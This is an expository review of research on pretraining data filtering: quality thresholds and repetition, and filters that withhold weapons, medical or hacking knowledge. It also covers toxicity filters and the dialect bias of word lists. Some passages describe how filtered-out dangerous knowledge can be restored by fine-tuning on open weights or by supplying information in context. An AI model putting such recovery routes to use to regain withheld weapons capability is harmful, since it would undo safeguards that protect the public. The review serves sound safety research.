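Language models can learn from good text for more epochs than the four-epoch rule suggests if developers adjust the training. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten epochs of Li and colleagues' strictly filtered dataset with one epoch of the web text it was selected from, which is ten times larger. Both runs therefore used the same number of training tokens. The filtered dataset gave better results at every compute budget tested, as long as the researchers increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorisation.

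The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on 252 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on the 22 core tasks for different amounts of repetition of the filtered data.

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
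| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Training for ten epochs lowered performance by 6.1 points at the usual weight decay, and doubling the weight decay recovered 3.4 of them. Chai and Xiong used one training recipe throughout, so their estimates may overstate the harm from repetition for a developer who adjusts the recipe.

This result is good evidence that strict filtering can still help when text is scarce, but it covers only two thresholds. Training on the top 30% for a little over three epochs might have beaten both. Fang and colleagues also expect the strict filter to do worse than the looser one once data is much scarcer than compute. They think the looser dataset would probably be better with enough compute to train on it for two epochs, which takes as many tokens as 20 epochs of the strict one.

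A developer can also repeat some of the documents above the threshold more often than others. Fang and colleagues tested this by basing the number of copies of each document on its score. When they had far more text than they needed, using one copy of each of the best documents scored 46.1, and using up to four copies scored 46.0. When text was scarce, using up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the others scored 41.2, while two schemes that repeated all the selected documents equally scored 40.4. The last difference is small enough to be noise, but it is in the direction that the repetition results would suggest.

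### When unfiltered text wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto looked for the dataset that gives the best model when compute is unlimited. Training repeatedly on all of Common Crawl was infeasible, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from a crawl of 240 trillion, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They tried increasingly long runs for each model and adjusted the weight decay to reduce the harm from repetition. They measured the loss on general web text, educational web pages and synthetic text.

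On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions.

| Filter | Tokens kept | Unique tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| At least two English stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Limits on repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English classifier | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| Li and colleagues' full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

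With little compute, unfiltered text gave worse results than any of the five filters. With a 15-million-parameter model, there was no sign that unfiltered text would ever overtake any of the four looser filters, even in runs of 100 billion tokens. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, unfiltered text eventually beat all five filters, and did so earlier in training as the models got larger. The lowest loss overall, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were much noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

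The full pipeline, which filters most strictly, left only 14 million tokens, and that may be too few to train a useful model. The researchers therefore also tested it with about 100 million tokens, slightly more than the RefinedWeb version had. Unfiltered text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They then added junk to the unfiltered sample, either random strings drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion training tokens, except where the shuffled pages outweighed the real ones eight to one. The random strings mostly did not help, but they did less damage to larger models.

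Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information about which words occur together. But they also make the model worse at predicting how normal pages begin, because the first word of a shuffled page is unpredictable and the model can't yet tell that the page is shuffled. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, also found that models tolerate moderate noise. When they added noise to training data at several levels, the effective amount of data fell proportionally less than its quality did.

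Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough capacity to learn bad text without disturbing what it has learned from good text. They prove this for a much simpler linear model. If the model can tell the different kinds of data apart by their inputs and has enough capacity for all of them, the extra kinds add no error. With too little capacity, the kinds compete for it and the error rises.

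False statements are different, since a model can't separate them from true ones by their style. For a question with one right answer, let *P* be the share of the relevant training text that supports that answer. In another simple model, which predicts by averaging over similar training examples, a filter lowers the error by

−log(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *w*/*c*),

where *w* is the share of wrong-answer text that the filter keeps and *c* is the share of right-answer text that it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps half of the right text and a fifth of the wrong text. If *P* is 0.5, the improvement is 0.36, but if *P* is 0.92, it is only 0.05. A filter that removes right answers more often than wrong ones makes the error larger.

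The researchers estimated how common wrong answers are by having GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge web pages that shared keywords with MMLU questions in four subjects. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the right answer. Among the rest, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1, which puts *P* at 0.92 or higher. The check is brief and covers subjects with distinctive vocabulary, so it would not reveal topics on which false pages are common.

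### How much compute would that take?

The advantage of unfiltered text in these experiments depends on tiny datasets. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one epoch on the unfiltered 670-million-token sample before it did better than the same model trained on the RefinedWeb version. It needed about three epochs on a 2-billion-token sample and about ten on a 10-billion-token sample. The largest sample was therefore 15 times the size of the smallest but required about 150 times as much training. On that largest sample, a model with 80 million parameters never did better with unfiltered text.

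Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to the full 240 trillion tokens. They measured training compute in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, which number roughly six times the parameters times the training tokens. One projection assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four epochs. In both, unfiltered text starts to outperform filtered text near 10³⁰ FLOPs. According to an estimate they cite, the largest training runs today use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030.

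The two projections describe very different models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. One assumes four epochs of 240 trillion tokens, or 960 trillion tokens in total, which at 10³⁰ FLOPs allows about 170 trillion parameters. The other assumes 600 tokens per parameter, which with the same compute gives a model of about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the data about 42 times. Both projections also extrapolate from a pool of 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. An error of a factor of ten or more in the compute would not be surprising.

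The projection also compares only two options, unfiltered text and a set of rules that keeps 13% of the tokens. A developer could instead keep 30% or 50%, and some looser filter would probably beat the 13% version long before unfiltered text did. The researchers expect filtering to remain important while compute is limited.

They list several other limits. They tested only dense models, which use every parameter to process every token, while many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. They did not weight the data, change the mixture during training, or train the models further after pretraining. Their crawl predates 2023 and so contains little AI-generated text. Small random samples also contain fewer duplicates than a whole crawl.

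### Does scale matter when text is plentiful?

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best threshold depends on compute even when a developer has enough text to avoid repetition. They ranked pages by similarity to benchmark questions, trained more than 500 models, and fitted scaling laws to the results. Keeping the top 3% of tokens was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and keeping the top 30% was best at 10²³.

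A shortage of data can't explain this. The researchers' larger pool has 24 trillion tokens, so its top 3% contains 720 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²³ FLOPs needs only about 580 billion, so even the strict threshold would have left enough text to train without repetition. Their explanation is that larger models benefit more from diverse data.

The 30% figure is an extrapolation, because the largest models in the fits used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. If both figures are right, the best retention rate grows with the cube root of compute. For a run the size of Li and colleagues' threshold sweep, that gives about 12%, close to the 10% they chose with a different classifier. But it would also mean keeping the whole pool for any run above about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is far less compute than today's largest runs use. That seems too early to stop filtering, although the pool had already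 been filtered with the RefinedWeb rules and was much cleaner than a raw crawl.

Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend in models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained at several percentile thresholds, and did not find it. They write in an appendix heading and a caption that the best threshold depends on compute, but in the discussion under that heading they report no clear trend once they account for noise. They think extrapolation probably explains why Mizrahi and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

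Their objection is fair for the 30% figure, but their test could easily have missed the trend. Their runs used between about 6 × 10¹⁸ and 9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Under the cube-root rule, the best retention rate would rise only from about 1% to 6% over that range, and a shift that small would be hard to distinguish from noise. The two teams also used different filters, and a trend for pages that resemble the test questions may not hold for pages that resemble general examples of good writing. Because Nait Saada and colleagues avoided repeated data, their result is not evidence against loosening a filter when text runs short.

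The best evidence from a production model comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Reflection, the company that trained Beam, divided its English web text into 20 quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens and tested how many to keep. Keeping the top three tiers worked best at the smallest scale, and keeping the top six worked best at the largest scales tested. The final run was much larger still, so the developers kept nine tiers, or 45% of the tokens.

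The developers designed their tests to include the effect of repetition. Short test runs usually hide the shortage of text that a strict threshold causes, so the developers cut each smaller model's supply of text in proportion to the length of its run. Each model then trained on each source about as many times as Beam would. Any developer can do the same without any extra training.

Chai and Xiong found that repetition hurts models of every size about equally when the number of epochs and the unique tokens per parameter stay the same. Both stayed the same here for any given number of tiers, so more repetition at larger scales can't explain why the best threshold moved from three tiers to six. A more likely explanation is that larger models lose less from mediocre text or gain more from variety, which fits the results of both Mizrahi and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues.

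The evidence from Beam has gaps. Reflection reports which setting was best at each scale but not by how much, and it treats differences in compute efficiency below 5% as noise. If three tiers and six tiers were nearly tied, the shift could be partly due to chance. Nobody tested nine tiers against a stricter setting at Beam's full size. The classifier is also Reflection's own, and the appendix on web quality lists the signals the developers computed for each page but gives no thresholds for them.

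The best threshold seems more likely than not to loosen as scale increases, even when text is plentiful. Two teams found this trend with different filters, and the study that didn't find it covered a range in which it would have been small. The size of the trend is much less certain. A developer who applies the top 10% threshold from Li and colleagues' sweep to a far larger run is probably filtering too strictly, but the available experiments don't show whether 20% or 50% would be better.

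### What Beam's 45% is a share of

Beam's threshold of 45% of tokens can't be compared directly with keeping the top 10% of documents, because it applies only to text that had already passed other filters. The English part of the crawl had 47.0 trillion tokens after deduplication. Hand-written rules cut this to 14.9 trillion, and keeping 45% of that left 6.7 trillion, or about 14% of the deduplicated English text.

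Beam trained on 8.3 trillion tokens of English web text. Keeping only three tiers would have left about 2.2 trillion tokens, so training would have taken nearly four epochs. With nine tiers, it took about 1.5 epochs on average. The developers repeated the best tiers up to about twice and gave lower tiers less weight, which made training about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling all nine tiers equally.

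Hand-written rules can discard useful, scarce text as easily as a classifier can. Before applying any such rules, Reflection's developers separated technical pages from the rest and gave each subject its own filters. They later tested the usual rules, with their standard thresholds, on the science, code and mathematics web pages they had kept. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all, or 13% of the unique text in Beam's training data.

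## How are thresholds set for filters against dangerous knowledge, and what do they achieve?

Developers set most published thresholds for these filters by deciding how much data to remove or by maximising the F1 score. The filters do work. In experiments by two teams, they removed between a third and a half of a model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions related to weapons, with little visible loss elsewhere. It is much less clear which threshold is best, because only a few teams have trained models at several thresholds, and few experiments compare loose thresholds with strict ones.

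Wrongly keeping a document and wrongly removing one can both do more harm here than in a quality filter. A model learns almost nothing from one page of spam among billions, but it might learn exactly what the developer wants to withhold from one clear protocol for altering a virus. Wrong removals do more harm because they fall mostly on subjects such as virology and immunology, so a filter that removes 5% of all documents could remove most of the text that a vaccine researcher would want a model to know.

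Many researchers test these filters with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological, chemical or cyber weapons but harmless in themselves. Small models learn too little to score well on it, so some researchers instead filter all of medicine or biology out of the training data and measure how much of that subject the model still learns.

### How little has to slip through

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missed documents directly in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens of short stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the dangerous knowledge. They had made the Spanish versions by machine translation, so they knew every story's correct label and could let any share of the Spanish through. The model predicted Spanish badly when all the Spanish was removed, but its predictions improved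 quickly once even a few Spanish stories got through the filter.

If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, the last few percentage points of recall matter far more than the earlier ones. But a language may be unusually hard to withhold, because any Spanish story teaches common words and grammar that help with every other one. A document about one toxin may teach very little about another.

The same team compared a narrow filter with a broad one. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia after removing either just the biology articles or those on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 85 million tokens after the narrow filter and 92 million after the broad one, only about 8% more.

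### A keyword list, then a classifier

The most detailed public experiment comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of annealing data, which contained more science and more question-and-answer text. They filtered both datasets to remove knowledge related to biological weapons.

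The filter starts with a list of 6,178 terms, which Llama 3.3 extracted from 15,231 scientific papers on the topics that WMDP covers. A term stayed on the list only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. The filter flags any document that contains two or more of the terms. Many are names of obscure viruses and cell lines, but the list also includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

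A classifier can then review the flagged documents and release those that score below a threshold, which O'Brien and colleagues set at 0.0105. The classifier flags a document if any chunk of it passes the threshold, and nothing suggests that its scores are calibrated. The only property of the threshold they mention is that it removes about 5% of the annealing documents, so it works much like a percentile threshold. They did little tuning, to avoid overfitting, and deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

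In the annealing data, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 reduced this to 4.96%, and a threshold of 0.5 would have reduced it to 2.02%. In the pretraining data, the list alone removed 8.42%, and adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%.

On the team's test set, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Shilov and colleagues cite these figures as an example of how much useful data such filters waste. The waste is much greater on real web pages, because dangerous documents are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up over a third of the total by the team's definition. The labels that the team collected to train the classifier give a better estimate. Of about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, Llama 3.3 labelled about 8,500 as dangerous. The list's precision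 on web pages is therefore about 11%, which means it removes nearly eight harmless documents for each dangerous one. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also removes about 11% of what the list flags in the pretraining data, roughly as many documents as Llama would remove.

The recall figure may be too high, because the list had already flagged every web document in the test set and so couldn't miss any of them. The other dangerous documents were scientific papers, or lectures, exams and articles that a language model had rewritten from those papers. The test therefore contained no dangerous web page that uses fewer than two of the listed terms, and it is unknown how common such pages are. Even if the list catches 98% of dangerous documents, roughly 70,000 would remain among the 410 million documents in the pretraining data.

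### Scores for each combination

O'Brien and colleagues trained a model for each combination of the two filters and measured dangerous knowledge with two versions of WMDP's biology section. The multiple-choice version leaves out 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In the completion version, the model never sees the options together, and its answer is the one it rates as the most likely continuation. Random guessing scores 25% on both. In the table, "both stages" means the keyword list followed by the classifier at 0.0105. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

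| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Dangerous, multiple choice | Dangerous, completion | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| List alone | List alone | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 75.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 |
| List alone | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 76.9 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 78.4 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
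| Both stages | List alone | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 77.2 | 48.9 | 55.7 |

All four filtered models score much lower than the unfiltered one on the two dangerous-knowledge tests, and on the completion test they do no better than guessing. Their averages across the two tests range from 29.9 to 31.0, a spread about as large as the sampling error, which is about one point with around a thousand questions in each test. Removing 9% of the annealing documents instead of 5% had no measurable benefit.

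The choice of test can change which filter looks stricter. On the full set of multiple-choice questions, the list alone gave a lower score than the mixed pipeline in the third row, 39.9 against 41.2. Without the questions that models can guess, the mixed pipeline gave the lower score.

Filtering lowered the general scores slightly at most. Most of the variation comes from LAMBADA, and that test seems to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to filtering, since another table in the same paper lists an unfiltered baseline at 51.9 instead of 47.1. Averages over the other three tests all lie between 58.3 and 59.2. The clearest drop was on MMLU, where both models annealed on data filtered by the list alone scored about 1.7 points below the unfiltered model, as would be expected if the list removes a lot of harmless science. The comparison isn't quite clean, however, because in the mixed pipeline the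 team replaced the removed annealing documents with others that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which gave that model extra science in place of what it lost.

The most informative comparison would be with a looser filter. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model filtered at a threshold of 0.5 throughout, but they left it out of their table of results for the filtered models. If that model does as poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge as the other filtered models, the stricter filters removed several times more text than necessary. If it does much better, the documents scoring between 0.0105 and 0.5 matter even though they look mostly harmless. Since the weights are public, testing the model would take only a few hours and no training.

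### Choosing a point on a curve

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested a range of thresholds. They scored each document for harmfulness relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. They then plotted harmful knowledge against useful abilities in a set of curves, with one point for each threshold.

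The researchers found that overly strict filtering mainly hurts chemistry and biology, so they compared filters on the trade-off between removing dangerous knowledge and preserving ability in those subjects. The filter they chose caused no clear decline on prose, code, MMLU overall or its science questions. Mathematics results were noisier, better than without filtering at some thresholds and worse at others.

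At the threshold they highlight, 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the part that reflects knowledge fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, a drop of one third. Each accuracy has an uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true drop is probably between about 22% and 44%. The same calculation for the Deep Ignorance models, using their multiple-choice scores, gives drops of 35% to 50%. The figures are roughly similar in size, though the two teams used different models and questions.

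The filter's effect on knowledge might be larger than the score indicates. Models can answer many WMDP questions from the options alone, so some of the remaining 5.8 points may reflect skill at taking tests, which no filter would remove. But Chen and colleagues chose the threshold from the same curves that they report, and picking an attractive point from noisy results tends to overstate the effect. Training a new pair of models with the threshold at 0.939 would be a fairer test.

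Their comparison of classifiers gives a reason not to choose a filter by its F1 score. They had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. The harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model without the usual refusals, and the harmless ones were answers to MMLU questions about chemistry and biology. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counts as harmful, had the best F1 score on this test, 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

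Running the large model over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so the small one scanned everything, and in one variant the large one served as a second step. Models trained on data from this two-step filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the small classifier alone worked well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two-step filter did worse because real web pages differ from the synthetic test documents, and because a prompt may not capture a definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. The second step may also simply have cleared the documents that mattered. If it could only clear documents that the first step had flagged, it could only lower recall.

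The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the intended kind of information, which checks the filter's precision but not its recall.

### What maximising F1 leaves in

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to withhold medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology. For most of their experiments, they used the threshold with the highest F1 score because they considered F1 the fairest way to balance precision against recall. This is reasonable for comparing filters, but it's probably a bad default for a developer who wants to withhold something dangerous.

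In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also withheld medical documents from the training data, using a simple classifier with an F1 score of 0.78 on educational web pages. The threshold that maximises F1 would have left 15% of the medical documents in the data, so they instead removed the highest-scoring documents until 20% of the tokens were gone. This removed 99% of the medical documents.

DETER needs a second threshold because it does more than filter. Every 50 training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting a set of medical documents. Including a harmless document in that set does extra damage, because the model then trains against it. The threshold for this set is 0.75, which selects only the top 5% of tokens.

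| Threshold | Medical documents caught (recall) | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 | 85% | about 72% | 0.78 |
| Top 20% of tokens, for removal | 99% | 45% | 0.62 |
| Top 5% of tokens, for training against | 51% | 94% | 0.66 |

The precision in the first row is calculated from the F1 score and recall, and the F1 scores in the other two rows are calculated from the recall and precision. Both thresholds that the researchers used have lower F1 scores than the one they rejected. Yet each makes sense for its purpose, because in each case one kind of error is much worse than the other.

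For every 1,000 medical documents, the F1-maximising threshold misses 150 and removes about 330 harmless documents, while the stricter one misses 10 and removes about 1,210. The stricter threshold thus removes about six more harmless documents for each additional medical document it catches. That seems worthwhile if a model can learn a lot from very few documents, as Shilov and colleagues' Spanish experiment suggests. However, Glarou and Jaggi do not report training a model on documents filtered at the F1-maximising threshold, so the size of the stricter threshold's benefit is unknown.

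Their recall estimate is better supported than the one for the Deep Ignorance keyword list, because it comes from a random sample of 50,000 web documents, part of which they kept for testing. However, a language model labelled the sample, so the 99% measures agreement with that model, whose labels had an F1 score of 0.89 against 300 documents that the researchers labelled by hand.

The filter also weakened performance on ordinary biology. In the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, it raised the loss on correct answers by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions, and only 0.03 for other general questions.

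### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Much of the harmless text lost to a strict threshold comes from documents that also contain dangerous text. A news report on hydroponic farming may contain one sentence about salmonella, and a document filter has to keep or remove the whole report. Rathi and Radford built a classifier that scores every token in its context. Training can then keep the flagged tokens as context without teaching the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder.

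They compared token filtering with ordinary document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, setting each threshold by the share of tokens it removed, from 3% to 50%. Token filtering gave the better trade-off throughout this range. For the same damage to the model's predictions of medical text, it did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

The gap widened with scale. The researchers calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens had used more than 7,000 times that much compute, and the model trained with document filtering about 30 times. It is easy to read too much into the larger figure, because it measures the prediction of medical text, which the placeholder filter keeps the model from being trained to do. Models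 with either filter scored close to chance on two medical exams, so the exams show a much smaller difference between the filters.

Token filtering had a further advantage when the researchers later trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

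### Lowering the threshold to rescue a weak classifier

Real classifiers for dangerous knowledge may be much less accurate than a classifier for medicine. To see how much this matters, Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's decisions at random. At first, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Flipping one decision in ten raises this to about 19% (0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1). Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, while further increases did less additional harm. Shilov and colleagues found the same pattern with Spanish.

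The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold until the filter catches nearly all the text it targets, and to accept that it will also remove text it should keep. Suppose the filter then removes 99% of medical text and 45% of everything else. A larger model with more compute can make up for losing almost half of the other text, but it will have difficulty learning medicine from the remaining 1% of medical text.

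The experiments, on models of up to 521 million parameters, support this in part. With enough scale, stricter token filtering gave a better trade-off between weakening medical predictions and preserving general ones, but at any fixed model size it made general predictions worse. Rathi and Radford conclude that even bad classifiers can make good filters if compute is unlimited.

That conclusion goes further than the test, which varied the threshold of the best classifier, not a bad one. Lowering a threshold catches documents that score as slightly suspicious, but it misses dangerous ones that score as clearly harmless, such as a procedure described in everyday words. A classifier that made many such errors would need a threshold so low that the filter removed most of the data.

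The experiments also relied on having plenty of spare text, which was possible because a model with 521 million parameters needs only about 10 billion tokens. For a large model, the remedy would use up scarce text as well as compute.

### What fine-tuning and search can restore

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the subject that was filtered out. Filtering resists this better than most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers related to biological threats, and the models still showed substantial resistance. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that this is more than ten times as much training as earlier post-training safeguards could withstand.

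DETER's figures seem to contradict this. Glarou and Jaggi found that after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, their filtered model with 1 billion parameters predicted the text of such papers as well as an unfiltered one. With their additional training against medical documents, it took 2.09 million tokens. But a model can get a long way towards predicting this text by learning how medical papers are written. When the filtered model with 521 million parameters reached the same point, it still lacked the medical facts. Its loss on medical questions was 1.54 above that of the unfiltered model, compared with 1.37 above before the fine-tuning.

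No threshold protects against information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the abstract of a paper that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. A filtered model with a search tool could use whatever it finds, so filtering helps most with knowledge that is hard to find online. The team also notes that when dangerous information is easy to find online, a person could get it without the model.

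### A deployed case: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to a leading open-weight model. It said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so it has a strong reason to limit the knowledge the model contains before release.

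*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. Filtering therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and an attacker would still find the new model far more useful.

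This may not be a fair test of filtering pretraining data. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably filtered only the later data, and the model kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. A filter can remove examples of attacks, but a strong programmer can work out how a program fails without them.

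### Can a filter be precise enough for the largest models?

Shilov and colleagues doubt that filters can accurately separate dangerous text from useful text, because good labels are expensive at the scale of pretraining, dangerous passages often sit inside harmless documents, and much of the knowledge has both good and bad uses. They also argue that larger models learn more from each example, so the same number of missed documents becomes more dangerous as models improve. If they are right, a developer would have to choose between keeping some dangerous text and losing a lot of useful text.

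O'Brien and colleagues are more optimistic. They think better classification is a tractable engineering problem and see no inherent limit to filtering. A classifier can clear most of the documents that their own keyword list flags, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Token filtering is more precise and can reduce the trade-off even if the labelling problem isn't completely solved.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, although the first argument about larger models might have predicted the opposite. They warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, and they call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. The number of missed documents also grows with the dataset. At the error rates assumed above for the Deep Ignorance keyword list, a dataset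 of 20 trillion tokens would contain nearly 3 million dangerous documents after filtering, compared with 70,000 in the original dataset of 500 billion tokens.

Labelling may become harder too. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a developer at the frontier has no more capable model to use. This seems to matter little for recognising a document's subject, which last year's model can do well. It is a more serious problem for text that helps a model develop a dangerous ability without mentioning anything dangerous, because a classifier trained to recognise a subject will miss that text at any sensible threshold.

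Precision therefore seems achievable for narrow facts that appear in few documents, such as how a particular virus was altered, but much less achievable for skills that a model can assemble from ordinary material. The Deep Ignorance and Kimi results fit this pattern, although they are weak evidence for it because the two cases differ in many other ways.

Some methods make precision less important. Shilov and colleagues propose training so that flagged documents update only a small, dedicated part of the model, which the developer deletes afterward. Dangerous documents that the classifier misses tend to update the same part, so deleting it removes much of what the model learned from them. In a test on Wikipedia, this withheld biology with less damage to other subjects than either the narrow or the broad filter, but used about 6% more compute. The model had only 254 million parameters, so the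 method is still untested on the problem of scale that motivated it.

A developer can also reduce the harm from wrong removals after training. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a version that has learned the withheld material. They found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could produce the second version by training the filtered model further on the removed text instead of training a new one from scratch. If biologists with a legitimate need could use that version, the developer could set a much stricter threshold for everyone else.

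## What does a stricter toxicity threshold do to a model's behaviour, and whose writing does it remove?

A stricter toxicity threshold makes a language model produce less toxic text straight after pretraining, but also makes it somewhat worse at recognising toxic text. Very strict filtering may also make the model harder to correct later. Toxicity filters remove harmless writing too. In the worst documented case, a word list removed text in African American English nearly seven times as often as text in White-aligned English.

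### Lists, scorers and their thresholds

Some filters for explicit content check a page's web address instead of its text. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes one such filter, used for the OSCAR 22.01 corpus. It relies on a list of about 3.7 million adult entries that schools also use to control internet access. This method has no threshold to adjust, and it labels every page on a listed site as adult, including harmless ones.

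Word-list filters check a page's text, but only for single words. C4's filter removes a whole page if it contains one listed word, using a list first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited this filter, and the paper's counts imply that it removed about 8% of documents but 21% of tokens. Removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and surviving pages about 430, because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

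Many developers use a published toxicity scorer instead. The most common is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit trained on online comments that people had rated for insults, threats and obscenity. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) notes that Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

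A scorer trained on comments can do badly on web pages even at its best threshold. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tested HateBERT, a small model for detecting hate speech in social media posts. At 0.05, the best threshold they found, it caught only 29% of toxic pages, with a precision of 63%. This was partly because the test also covered sexual content, self-harm and crime, which HateBERT had never learned to detect. Further training on labelled web pages raised the share it caught to 78% and its precision to 85%.

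Perspective did better in a separate test on 491 pages that experts had labelled. Mendu and colleagues split each page into 500-character chunks, used the highest chunk score as the page's score, and set the threshold at 0.4. Precision was 80%, but recall was only 51%.

Developers can also raise recall by combining scorers. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). They then scored their training data with two cheaper classifiers and kept the higher score for each page. One classifier is a small model trained on such ratings, and the other is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model given written scoring instructions.

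| Classifier | Recall for pages rated 1 or more | Recall for pages rated 3 or more | F1 score over all six ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker used for The Pile | 3% | 9% | – |
| Llama Guard | 10% | 26% | – |
| Small trained model | 77% | 68% | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 89% | 52% | 0.35 |
| Higher of the last two | 95% | 75% | 0.36 |

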